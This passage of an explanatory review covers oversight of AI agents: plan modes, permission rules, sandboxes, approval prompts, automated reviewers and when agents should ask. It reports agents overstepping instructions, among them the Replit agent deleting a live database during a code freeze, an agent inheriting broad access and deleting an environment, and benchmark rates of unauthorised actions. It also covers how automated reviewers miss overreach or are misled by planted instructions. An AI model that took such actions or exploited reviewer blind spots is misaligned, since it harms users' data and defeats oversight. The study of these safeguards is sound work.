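In the lab, most participants gave nearly every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity and partly because they had little time. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on their own research and kept more steps for themselves, such as reading papers closely and developing the main argument. A short test may therefore overstate how much of a plan people want to delegate.

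### Plan modes for code and spreadsheets

Commercial coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, have a "plan mode". In this mode, the agent reads the relevant files and runs commands to learn how the program is structured, then proposes which files to change and how. The programmer can ask for revisions before the agent edits anything.

Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners about such plans. Six described skimming them, limiting the time they spent on them or letting them through, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. Participants often had a reason, such as being able to reverse the change later or intending to check the code. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. Another lost half an hour during deployment because of a section they had skipped.

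Careful reading of a plan would not have caught every problem, such as one plan's reliance on a connection blocked by a network restriction that appeared only deep in another team's documentation. A good plan did not guarantee a good result either. One interviewee had seen an agent explain the requirements correctly and then leave some out. Felder and colleagues also cite a study by Liu and others of 16,991 programming-agent runs, in which good plans helped, poor plans were worse than none, and agents often departed from their instructions.

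Designers also have to decide how detailed a plan should be. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) reviewed 22 agent systems in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* and warned that too little detail undermines oversight while too much overwhelms users. Five of the twelve people who tried Magentic-UI found its plans wordy or thought single steps covered too much.

In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Microsoft researchers Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) describe a plan mode for Excel that keeps plans short, with at most seven steps of one sentence each. The agent asks questions first, but users can skip any of them, and the plan then shows any assumptions the agent made in place of answers. Users can also run the plan up to a chosen step and look at the spreadsheet before continuing.

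In early experiments, a single agent instructed to both plan and execute sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet while it was still planning. The researchers split the work between two agents. The planning agent has no tools for editing the spreadsheet, and the executing agent can read the plan but not rewrite it. These restrictions are a firmer guarantee than asking one agent to behave differently in each mode, but they don't ensure that the executing agent follows the plan well.

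Twenty-four people used the Excel agent with and without plan mode. With plan mode, they answered more questions at the start, made fewer refinements later and rated the tool more highly, but Kumar and colleagues found no notable difference between the finished workbooks. Planning seems to have led people to explain what they wanted earlier and made the process more pleasant, which may be worthwhile even if it didn't improve the workbooks. The tasks were open-ended, and people often discover what they want from a spreadsheet while building it, so these findings may not apply to work with a clear right answer.

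Waypoint, the system that Felder and colleagues built after their interviews, puts more into the plan but hides most of the technical detail until the user opens it. The visible part has four main elements:

- **Scope.** The plan lists what the agent will leave out, which sources it inspected and which it could not reach.
- **Assumptions.** Each assumption is labelled according to its support, such as evidence in the code, a named outside source, or nothing yet. If the code doesn't support an assumption, the agent must link it to a later test or describe what happens if it is false.
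- **Decisions.** For unusual choices, the agent gives its reason and the alternative it rejected.
- **Acceptance criteria.** These are yes-or-no conditions for finished work. Most name a test and its expected result, and the agent cannot tick off those that need human judgement.

The programmer can comment on any passage, edit it, reject an assumption or add a criterion. Assumptions count as accepted unless the programmer rejects them. Felder and colleagues chose this default to avoid a long series of confirmations, since one interviewee said that repeated prompts had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". The drawback is that unread assumptions also count as accepted.

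Sixteen participants, most of them working developers, planned two new features for a bookmark manager, one with Waypoint and one with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. With Waypoint, more of their requests concerned what the software should do and how to verify it, and fewer concerned how the plan was presented. They also reported more control and were more ready to accept the agent's plan, but they took longer. This readiness is an improvement only if the plan is sound. The comparison does not test how many mistakes participants would catch, because the agents wrote new plans in each session and participants did not all face the same mistakes.

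| Design | What the user can change | What keeps the agent to the plan | When the plan no longer fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-UI | The steps, directly or in chat | A model checks progress against the current step | The agent drafts a new plan for approval |
| Cocoa | The steps, who does each one, and the results | The agent works through the steps in order and stops at the user's own | The user edits the plan, and Cocoa replaces later steps if necessary |
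| Coding plan modes | The plan, mostly through chat | The model's own adherence to its instructions | The agent may depart from the plan |
| Excel plan mode | The steps, and how far to run them | Separate agents with different tools | The user stops at a chosen step and revises the rest |
| Waypoint | Steps, assumptions, decisions and criteria | Named tests, with a record of the results | The agent must record a reason for overriding a failed test |

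### When a plan looks right and is wrong

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested whether people can recognise a bad plan. They recruited 347 people online and analysed 248, after excluding those who failed an attention check and a few outliers. Each participant worked through six errands with a simulated assistant built on GPT-3.5. The plans were flawed for three errands and correct for the other three.

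One group of participants could edit the plans, another could correct the assistant's actions as it worked, a third could do both and a fourth could do neither. Everyone reported whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. An answer counted as correct if the person trusted a good plan or distrusted a flawed one. The ranges below show the lowest and highest group averages.

| Errand | Original plan | Participants who judged the plan correctly | Successful, plan not editable | Successful, plan editable |
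|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | Flawed | 11–27% | 0% | 10–13% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 11–21% | 72–78% | 66–75% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 3–10% | 42–44% | 36–52% |
| Weekday alarms | Correct | 80–97% | 89–95% | 75–82% |
| Return flights | Correct | 82–90% | 91–98% | 90–92% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 75–85% | 6–23% | 3–22% |

The currency task shows that a wrong plan can look right. The user wanted to buy €10,000 and then sell $5,000. The plan's first step was to log in, and its second covered both trades in a sensible order. But the assistant turned each main step into exactly one action, so it made the first trade but not the second. Participants who could edit the plan needed to split the second step in two, and few got the right result.

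Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, but editing damaged plans that were already correct. The average quality of the alarm plan fell from a perfect 5 to 4.3 in one editing group and 4.8 in the other, and significantly fewer people in those groups got the right alarms. Editing also increased mental demand and frustration and reduced people's confidence in the plans. Across all six errands, being able to edit made no significant difference to success.

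For the trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request. The success rate was 3–6% for people who could not correct the assistant's actions and 22–23% for those who could. People needed a way to intervene during the work because editing the plan did not address this mistake.

He and colleagues conclude that plausible plans mislead people into trusting an agent. The currency result supports this, but I would be more careful about drawing the same conclusion from the other two flawed plans in the table. The credit card plan lacked a step for finding the full card number, yet the assistant still succeeded about three times in four, so trusting it was not unreasonable. The television plan ended with a step to notify the user, which matched none of the assistant's available actions. Participants had a tutorial and could look up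 those actions, but the study was still partly testing how well they understood the way this assistant turned sentences into commands.

That limitation also makes the study relevant to real agents, whose users rarely know how a sentence in a plan will become an action. GPT-3.5 is several generations old. A current model would be much less likely to omit the second trade, but its plans might still contain false assumptions that are just as hard to spot.

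Stating those assumptions openly does not necessarily solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface for checking a computer-using agent's work that showed people the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. They were checking work the agent had already done, so they had more evidence than someone reading a plan.

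## Permission limits, approval prompts and automated reviewers

Removing the saved credit cards from Fowler's grocery accounts, or using a program that blocked every payment, would have prevented the egg purchase whatever the agent decided.

A *permission rule* is a limit that someone sets in advance and that software outside the model enforces. In the Lisbon example, "keep the extra cost under €150" is an instruction, which the agent may misread or forget. A payment card with a total spending limit of €150 is a permission rule. It would have allowed the €120 fare and then declined the €70 hotel fee.

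### A freeze that existed only in words

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted the live database even though he had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin later recovered the data.

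According to SaaStr, the agent had received repeated instructions about the freeze, including eleven warnings in capital letters. But Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, so it depended on the agent following those instructions. The test and live versions of the app also shared a database that the agent could change, though SaaStr had assumed that each version had its own.

Replit then separated the test and live databases. According to Replit's current documentation, its agent can no longer modify the live database and can only see a read-only copy of it, so an agent that ignored a freeze today could not directly delete the live data. It could still cause data loss indirectly, because when a user publishes a new version of an app, Replit copies changes in the test database's structure to the live one, including deleted tables. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the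 user to approve them, but this safeguard depends on the user reading the warning.

### How often agents go beyond their instructions

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents exceed their instructions, using 286 tasks built from 44 documented cases in which an agent had done so. Each task has a list of actions that the user did not authorise. In one, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum, but not post there from the user's account. The test environment deliberately left the unauthorised actions possible, so only the model's own judgement could prevent them. The agent could also ask a simulated user questions.

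The researchers ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent programs, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations. More reasoning made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high).

In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs when the task contained only ordinary pressures, which can come from old notes or messages from other people, and in 17.6% when it contained malicious instructions, so attacks were not the main cause. Agents also overstepped at similar rates whether or not the action did direct harm. The paper opens with a harmless case in which a user asks which emails she could delete and the agent deletes some promotions she didn't want, although the decision was supposed to be hers.

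Zhang and colleagues conclude that users can expect an agent to overstep in one of every five tasks they delegate. That is too strong for everyday use, since every test task was based on a known failure and put the agent under some pressure. But the researchers counted only the actions they had listed beforehand, and they limited each run to five minutes, while longer runs give an agent more chances to overstep.

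Written limits influence what agents do. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave coding agents harmless tasks with and without a sentence stating what the user had authorised. On Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, removing that sentence raised the rate of unrequested actions from 0% to 17.1%. Stating limits is therefore worthwhile, but users have to think of them first. Qu and colleagues also suspect that the agent was matching its behaviour to the wording of the sentence and not working out the boundaries of the task. If so, it may do badly with limits that are worded differently. *SNARE* (2026), which also tested coding agents on harmless tasks, found overstepping in 19.5% of runs, using scenarios designed to provoke it.

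### Rules and sandboxes

Course slides from UT Austin divide the design of a permission system into the questions of what the agent can access and when it must ask for permission. Most coding agents handle both with a combination of rules and a sandbox.

Claude Code has three kinds of permission rule. A deny rule blocks an action, an ask rule makes the program prompt the user, and an allow rule lets the action run. Claude Code checks them in that order and applies the first match, so an allow rule cannot make an exception to a deny rule. For example, if a company denies every command that controls its Amazon cloud account, a programmer cannot allow a harmless one that only lists files. This is inconvenient, but it prevents a narrow permission added in a hurry from weakening a broad prohibition.

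Rules for typed commands match text, so a rule against commands that begin with "git push", which send code to a shared server, does not match a push written in another form. Anthropic warns in its documentation that such a rule is not a security boundary around the program, and recommends a sandbox for limits that must hold. A *sandbox* uses the operating system to restrict which files and network addresses a program can reach, however the agent words the command.

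The two also cover different routes to the same data. The University of Vermont tells its staff and students that Claude Code can open a file with its built-in tools or by starting another program, such as Python. A control on the first route does not automatically cover the second, so an agent forbidden to read a file of passwords may still be able to open it through Python.

Many written rules have no enforceable equivalent. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, studied 481 public CLAUDE.md files, which hold developers' standing instructions to Claude Code. A language model identified 870 security rules among them, and two security practitioners independently checked a sample. About 4–16% of the rules had a matching built-in control, depending on how exact the match had to be.

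A deny rule can enforce "Do not run rails credentials" by blocking that command. No built-in control can enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens", because the controls match commands and file locations and cannot read the content of a commit. Developers write both rules as ordinary sentences in the same kind of file and get no feedback on which one the software will enforce.

Yan's percentages have three limitations. The search method found only about two-thirds of the eligible rules. Yan counted only controls that need no extra code, although a team can write its own program to scan for secrets, for example. Yan also checked whether a control existed, not whether developers had switched it on, so the share of rules that software actually enforces could be even lower.

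### Whose access the agent has

Even well-designed limits fail if the agent uses an account that is exempt from them. The best-known case is the outage involving Amazon's Kiro agent, which had inherited an engineer's access and bypassed a two-person sign-off. Amazon disputes what the case shows.

According to Gizmodo, anonymous employees told the Financial Times that Kiro had been working autonomously and chose to "delete and recreate the environment" that was causing a problem. Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the interruption affected one cost-reporting service in one region and prompted no customer inquiries. A spokesperson also told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation before every action by default.

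The two accounts differ more on who was to blame than on how the outage happened. In both, an engineer's role had broader permissions than it should have, and the agent could use all of them. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have caused the same outage. But companies often give experienced staff broad access assuming they will hesitate before deleting a live system, and an agent that inherits that access may not.

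Amazon has since required peer review for access to live systems. The Stack points out that the company did not specify who counts as a peer. Giving the agent its own account, with only the access its task needs, would address the problem more directly because the agent would not inherit any exemption.

### Why people approve almost everything

Rules cannot cover every action, so agents also use *approval prompts*, which let the user allow or refuse one specific action. A typical prompt in Claude Code shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command, and a question about whether to proceed. The user can agree once, agree and stop future prompts for similar commands, or refuse. A user who refuses can attach a comment, which the agent receives as the reason.

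Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that many people approve commands by reflex, known as *approval fatigue*.

The two percentages alone don't establish this. Most commands are routine, so a careful user might also approve 97% of them, and people reject plans for reasons of taste as well as safety. Users' settings are stronger evidence. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do nearly anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off. Experienced users approve actions automatically more often than new users, as *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes, though they also interrupt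 their agents more.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without prompts ("YOLO mode", after "you only live once"). In 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains.

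More attention would not have helped much in those 31 cases. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), prompts for a single command usually give the least information, often just the raw command on one line. Requests to edit a file tend to show the old and new text together. A better prompt for a command would describe its effects ("deletes 312 files, 40 of which have no backup"), although software cannot always work these out before the command runs.

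Another remedy is to limit what a quick approval allows. In the user study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. With the ordinary interface, that choice gave the agent unrestricted use of the tool. The paper's prototype confined each "Always Allow" to a specific boundary, so people could dismiss prompts without giving the agent unrestricted use. Similarly, a rule that a user saves from a prompt in Claude Code now covers only what the option named, such as commands that begin with "npm test".

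### One deletion in Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's main response to approval fatigue is auto mode, in which a second model, the *automated reviewer*, allows or blocks actions in the user's place. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. In October, Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps, so auto mode now matters to people who don't write code.

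Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, includes a case adapted from its internal incident log. A user asks the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program, and it may exist on the programmer's own computer, on a server shared with colleagues, or both. The agent lists the branches on the server, selects the ones that look old and prepares a command to delete them. In auto mode, the command goes through these steps:

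1. Claude Code checks the user's deny and ask rules. A deny rule would end the matter, and an ask rule would bring up a prompt even in auto mode. Suppose this user has neither.
2. It checks the allowed list. This covers tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, and specific commands that the user has allowed. A deletion is not on the list. Claude Code also suspends very broad allow rules, such as one for all Python programs, because they would let almost any command skip the review.
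3. It checks whether the action only edits files inside the project folder. Such edits run without review, since the programmer can inspect them later. This command affects a shared server, so it goes on to the reviewer.
4. The reviewer makes a fast yes-or-no judgement, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it would block, it considers the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides.
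5. The reviewer blocks the deletion, because the request was vague, the action is irreversible and the user may have meant only the local branches. Claude Code gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer way, not a way around the block. The agent could delete the local branches or ask the user which ones to remove.
6. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. When the agent is running as a background script and there is nobody to ask, the program stops it.

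The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic's engineers left out the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. Leaving out the results also protects the reviewer from instructions planted in a web page or file. When the engineers included both, the reviewer did worse on their test of overreaching actions.

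One drawback is that if, for example, a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel a job with a particular number, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

The reviewer's main difficulty is deciding what the user has agreed to. A general request is not consent to a drastic step. According to Anthropic's settings guide, "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which can overwrite colleagues' work on the server, but "force-push this branch" does. For a few actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, even an explicit request is not enough, and the user has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

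The reviewer also reads the CLAUDE.md file, so a rule that exists only in writing, like most of those Yan studied, gets a second reading from a model whose job isn't to finish the task. Such a rule is still weaker than a deny rule because both models may misread it.

### A sandbox first, then a reviewer

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar reviewer for requests to go beyond its sandbox. By default, the sandbox lets Codex edit files and run commands in its workspace but gives it no network access. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* separates this technical limit from the approval policy, which determines when Codex must ask to go beyond it. Users can answer those requests themselves or send them to the automated reviewer, called Auto-review.

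*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates how automated review reduces interruptions, using 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them without review. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person. Auto-review allowed 713 of these and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer alternative, and after the other three it stopped to ask, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720.

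| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What runs without review | Read-only tools, specifically allowed commands, edits in the project folder | Anything the sandbox permits |
| What the reviewer sees | The user's messages and written rules, and the agent's actions | The user's messages, and the agent's visible updates, actions and results |
| After a block | The agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way | The same |
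| After repeated blocks | The user gets prompts again after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | The program ends the agent's turn after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
| If the user disagrees | The user can mark the action for a retry or state the intention more exactly | The user can approve that exact action for one retry, which the reviewer checks again |

The Codex reviewer has more evidence and can look things up, so it could check where a job number came from. It is also more exposed to text from the agent or from web pages. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers sometimes misled it into approving commands. Neither company has shown that its choice is better overall.

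A sandbox reduces the number of decisions a reviewer has to make. *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for the product, advises users who see too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox's boundary first, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them. But the reviewer never sees what happens inside the sandbox, so an agent can damage the files in its workspace without asking for approval.

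### How many mistakes the reviewer makes

A reviewer can block a harmless action or allow a harmful one. In March 2026 Anthropic measured both kinds of error on real work by its own employees. The reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, which would be about two false alarms in a run of 500 actions. After a false alarm, the agent usually only has to retry.

According to Anthropic, the automated reviewer also let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. In one case, the user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed change but had not mentioned overwriting shared history.

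There are only 52 cases because each required an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to notice. Even if they were a random sample, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. They also exclude overreach that nobody noticed, since they came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later.

The fast first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones, which would mean more than 40 false alarms in the same run of 500 actions. Anthropic accepted more misses from the two stages together to avoid these false alarms. This is understandable, because users would probably go back to switching off a reviewer that interrupted them so often.

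OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3% of overreaching actions in a similar test, compared with 83% for Anthropic's. The figures don't show which product is better, because OpenAI's test used synthetic cases and Anthropic's used real ones.

### The test against people

A miss rate of 17% is worse than a careful expert's but better than that of someone who approves everything. In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison with people. It hired 1,053 professional testers through an outside research firm to work on coding tasks in a prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's response. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

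The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only six that it had allowed. That leaves 110 commands, about one in ten, that would have got past both.

Testers also caught fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate did not change with the length of the session. The testers' decline fits approval fatigue, but they missed five in six dangerous commands even before they had much chance to get tired. Reducing the number of prompts would not fix those early misses. Many testers may have been unable to judge the commands, or may have seen no reason to try.

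Anthropic sells the product it was testing, and it commissioned and published the study. The testers were also not working on their own projects. People whose own work is at risk might read commands more closely, so 13.6% is probably too low for many real users. This problem affects the comparison between early and late prompts less, since testers had equally little at stake throughout. Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the reviewer refused in this study, and a good reviewer needs to approve harmless commands as well as refuse harmful ones.

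Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The sessions came only from users who had agreed to share their data, and a model graded the harm. More importantly, users chose their own mode, and they may choose manual approval for work where errors are most serious.

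Anthropic also paid for outside tests of the reviewer against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, supplied attacks that the reviewer had missed, and Anthropic used them to improve the reviewer. Across these attacks and a second set that Anthropic never saw, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions that the attacks were built to find failures, so 7% is not the miss rate in ordinary use.

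In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of the attacks succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Without a reviewer, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so nearly all the resistance came from the models themselves. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer after the test.

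In a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the independent programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that a reviewer is better than constant prompts. But he notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more outside confirmation of the results on attacks. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. That seems safer where it is practical. A reviewer that catches 89% of attempts to delete a live database protects users less than Replit's current arrangement, in which the agent cannot modify the live database.

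### Keeping people for the few actions that matter

In March, Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. In August, it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Some engineers who use auto mode for most of their work still make exceptions for certain actions. Vorwerck (2026) interviewed several of them for *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic. One at the payroll company Gusto leaves auto mode whenever he works on live infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. A manager at Garner Health has configured it not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. Anthropic chose to feature these satisfied customers, but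 their exceptions are sensible because they cover actions that are hard to undo or that reach other people.

Ask rules let a user make such exceptions without leaving auto mode. In the Lisbon trip, the user could let the reviewer handle everything except payments and sent messages, and would then see three prompts, for the fare, the hotel fee and the email to the colleague. The user would care about each of these and could judge it without technical knowledge.

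People might review three prompts like these far better than the testers reviewed a long series of commands. Anthropic's study placed each dangerous command among routine ones and did not test careful review of rare, important actions, so it cannot show whether this is true.

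## When the agent should stop and ask

If an agent must ask before every payment, the user gets the same prompt for a €4 bus ticket they specifically requested as for a €400 fare the agent chose itself. The agent could instead decide case by case whether to ask, based on how likely the user is to want the action and how bad a mistake would be. Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, developed a method for this in 1999.

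### LookOut's three choices

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described LookOut, a scheduling assistant for the email program Outlook. Each time the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to see their calendar or make an appointment. It used a text classifier that had learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. LookOut then chose among three responses:

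- At a low probability it did nothing, and the user could still call it up by clicking an icon.
- At a middling probability it asked whether the user wanted help.
- At a high probability it opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment, which the user could edit before saving.

Several of Horvitz's twelve principles concern whether a system should act or ask. It should consider how uncertain it is about the user's goals and weigh the expected benefits of acting against the drawbacks. It should ask when the answer would settle an important doubt, while taking into account the annoyance of a needless question. It should also do less when it is unsure. When LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, for example, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. Other principles reduce the harm from wrong guesses by letting users easily dismiss the system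 or finish its work themselves.

Horvitz also measured how long people read a message before they turned to the calendar, and LookOut delayed its offers to match, so it waited longer after longer messages. If the user didn't answer a question, LookOut displayed an apology and disappeared.

### Act, ask or do nothing

Horvitz gave a value to each of four outcomes, since the system either acts or doesn't, and the user either wants the action or doesn't. A simpler version needs only three numbers:

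- *p* is the probability that the user wants the action.
- *B* is the benefit of acting if the user wants it.
- *L* is the loss from acting if the user does not.

If an action gains B with probability p and otherwise loses L, its expected value is pB − (1 − p)L. Doing nothing has a value of zero, so acting is better than doing nothing when **p > L/(B + L)**.

Suppose the Lisbon agent has found a non-refundable fare. Buying it is worth 10 if the user wants it and -90 if they don't. If the agent can only buy or not buy, it should buy only when p, the probability that the user wants the fare, is above 90/100, or 0.9.

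The agent can also ask the user, which takes attention and causes delay, a burden valued at *c*. If the user always answers correctly, the agent buys the fare only when the user wants it, so asking is worth pB − c. Asking is better than doing nothing when p > c/B. It is better than acting when the loss it prevents, (1 − p)L, exceeds c, which means p < 1 − c/L. The agent should therefore ask when **p is between c/B and 1 − c/L**. With c = 1, that range is 0.10 to 0.989, so the agent should ask about nearly every such fare.

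The thresholds shift with circumstances. Horvitz noted that an unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, so the system should be more certain before it acts. A user in a hurry loses more if the system does nothing, so it should act more readily. LookOut's users could set the values or the thresholds themselves.

LookOut had to estimate whether its user wanted help. An agent's user has already requested something, so p becomes the probability that a given step is part of that request. Doing nothing leaves the task unfinished, which may be worse than failing to open a calendar and would make B larger.

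### When the user misses most mistakes

The wide range of cases in which the agent should ask depends on the assumption that the user never approves an unwanted action. But in Anthropic's test, people refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

Suppose the user still approves every action they want but catches only a share *r* of the unwanted ones. Asking is now worth **pB − (1 − p)(1 − r)L − c**. It is better than acting without asking when p < 1 − c/(rL), and better than doing nothing when p > [(1 − r)L + c] / [B + (1 − r)L].

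With r = 0.136, the range shrinks to between about 0.897 and 0.918. Below this range, the agent should skip the purchase rather than rely on the user's check, and above it, asking costs more than it saves. The table shows how the range changes with the user's accuracy and the cost of asking. The last column uses p = 0.9, where acting and doing nothing are both worth zero.

| Unwanted actions the user catches | Cost of asking | Asking is best when p is between | Value of asking at p = 0.9 |
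|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.10 and 0.989 | 8.0 |
| 80% | 1 | 0.68 and 0.986 | 6.2 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.84 and 0.978 | 3.5 |
| 13.6% | 0.5 | 0.892 and 0.959 | 0.7 |
| 13.6% | 1 | 0.897 and 0.918 | 0.2 |
| 5% | 1 | Never | −0.55 |

Showing the effects of an action in the prompt could raise r, and making the prompt quicker to read lowers c. Raising r mainly extends the range downwards, because the agent can then safely propose actions it is less sure about. Lowering c mainly extends it upwards. Raising r from 13.6% to 50% helps far more here than halving c.

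With these numbers, asking is never the best choice once r falls below about 11%. Anthropic's testers started above that level but dropped below it in long sessions. An agent that asks too often could therefore wear its user down until asking no longer helps.

The calculation makes several assumptions that may not hold:

- **The user's accuracy is fixed.** A traveller looking at a €400 fare would probably catch far more than 13.6% of mistakes.
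- **The user never refuses an action they want.** Mistaken refusals would make asking less valuable.
- **The answer is only yes or no.** A user who replies "take the later flight" gives the agent something better to do, which makes asking more valuable.
- **The agent knows p, B and L.** The values here are invented, and a real agent would have to estimate them.

Reducing L can help more than improving the prompt. If the airline offers a free 24-hour hold, the loss from a wrong choice might be 5 instead of 90. The agent should then place the hold whenever p is above a third, and asking first is never worthwhile with a user who catches 13.6% of mistakes.

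### Placing checks in a long task

Horvitz's method treats each decision separately, but in a long task an early mistake can spoil every step after it. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps without an error only about 35% of the time. Checking every step is tedious, but waiting until the end to check can mean redoing most of the work.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, began by watching eight people supervise three existing agents on tasks such as booking a hotel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven disliked having to wait until the end to check. Most of the time, people followed the same cycle:

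1. **Confirmation.** The user compares the result with what they wanted.
2. **Diagnosis.** If it is wrong, the user goes through the record from the beginning to find the first bad step. In one run, the activity list had the agent clicking on 4 July, while the screenshot showed 9 July selected.
3. **Correction.** The user tells the agent what to change.
4. **Redo.** The agent repeats the work from that step onwards.

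Their model uses this cycle to find the schedule of checks that takes the least time. Suppose the user has verified the work up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. The expected time from there to the end of the task has three parts:

- the time to confirm the result at step j
- the probability that every step since i was right, multiplied by the expected time for the rest of the task
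- for each step that might contain the first error, the probability that it does, multiplied by the time to find the error, correct it, redo the work up to j and finish the task

If each step succeeds with probability *s*, the chance that every step after *i*, through step *j*, succeeds is *s*^(*j*−*i*). The chance that the first error after step *i* is at step *m* is *s*^(*m*−*i*−1) × (1 − *s*), because every step between *i* and *m* must succeed and step *m* must fail.

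The algorithm starts from the last step, where there is always a check, and works backwards. For each starting point, it calculates the expected time for every possible next check and keeps the quickest. It allows steps to have different success rates. In a simulated 16-step task with four unreliable steps in the middle, the algorithm placed checks closer together around those steps.

Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedules on 48 people from a university community, who supervised a simulated agent with planted errors. Each person did three tasks twice, once with the model's checks and once with a single check at the end. The two versions of each task differed in content but had the error in the same place.

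| Task | Steps | Success per step | Chance of a run with no error | Time saved by the extra checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a shopping cart | 8 | 87.5% | 34% | 48 seconds (17%) |
| Editing an image | 12 | 91% | 32% | 17 seconds (7%) |
| Playing the cooking game Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 31% | 49 seconds (16%) |

The average time fell 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds. People finished about 29% faster when the error came early, but only 2% faster when it came in the middle and 4.5% slower when it came late. Each check also took 38% less time, since there were fewer steps to think about. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the extra checks and seven preferred a single check at the end.

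The time savings would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because every run in the comparison contained an error. At the success rates assumed in the model, about a third of runs would have had no errors, and extra checks in those runs would only have added time.

The human study compared the model's schedule only with a single final check, so it also cannot show how much the placement of the checks matters. In simulations, Zhou and colleagues compared the model's schedule with checks at random points. The best random schedule had the same number of checks as the model's and was only slightly slower. When all the steps are about equally reliable, a sensible number of checks may matter more than their positions.

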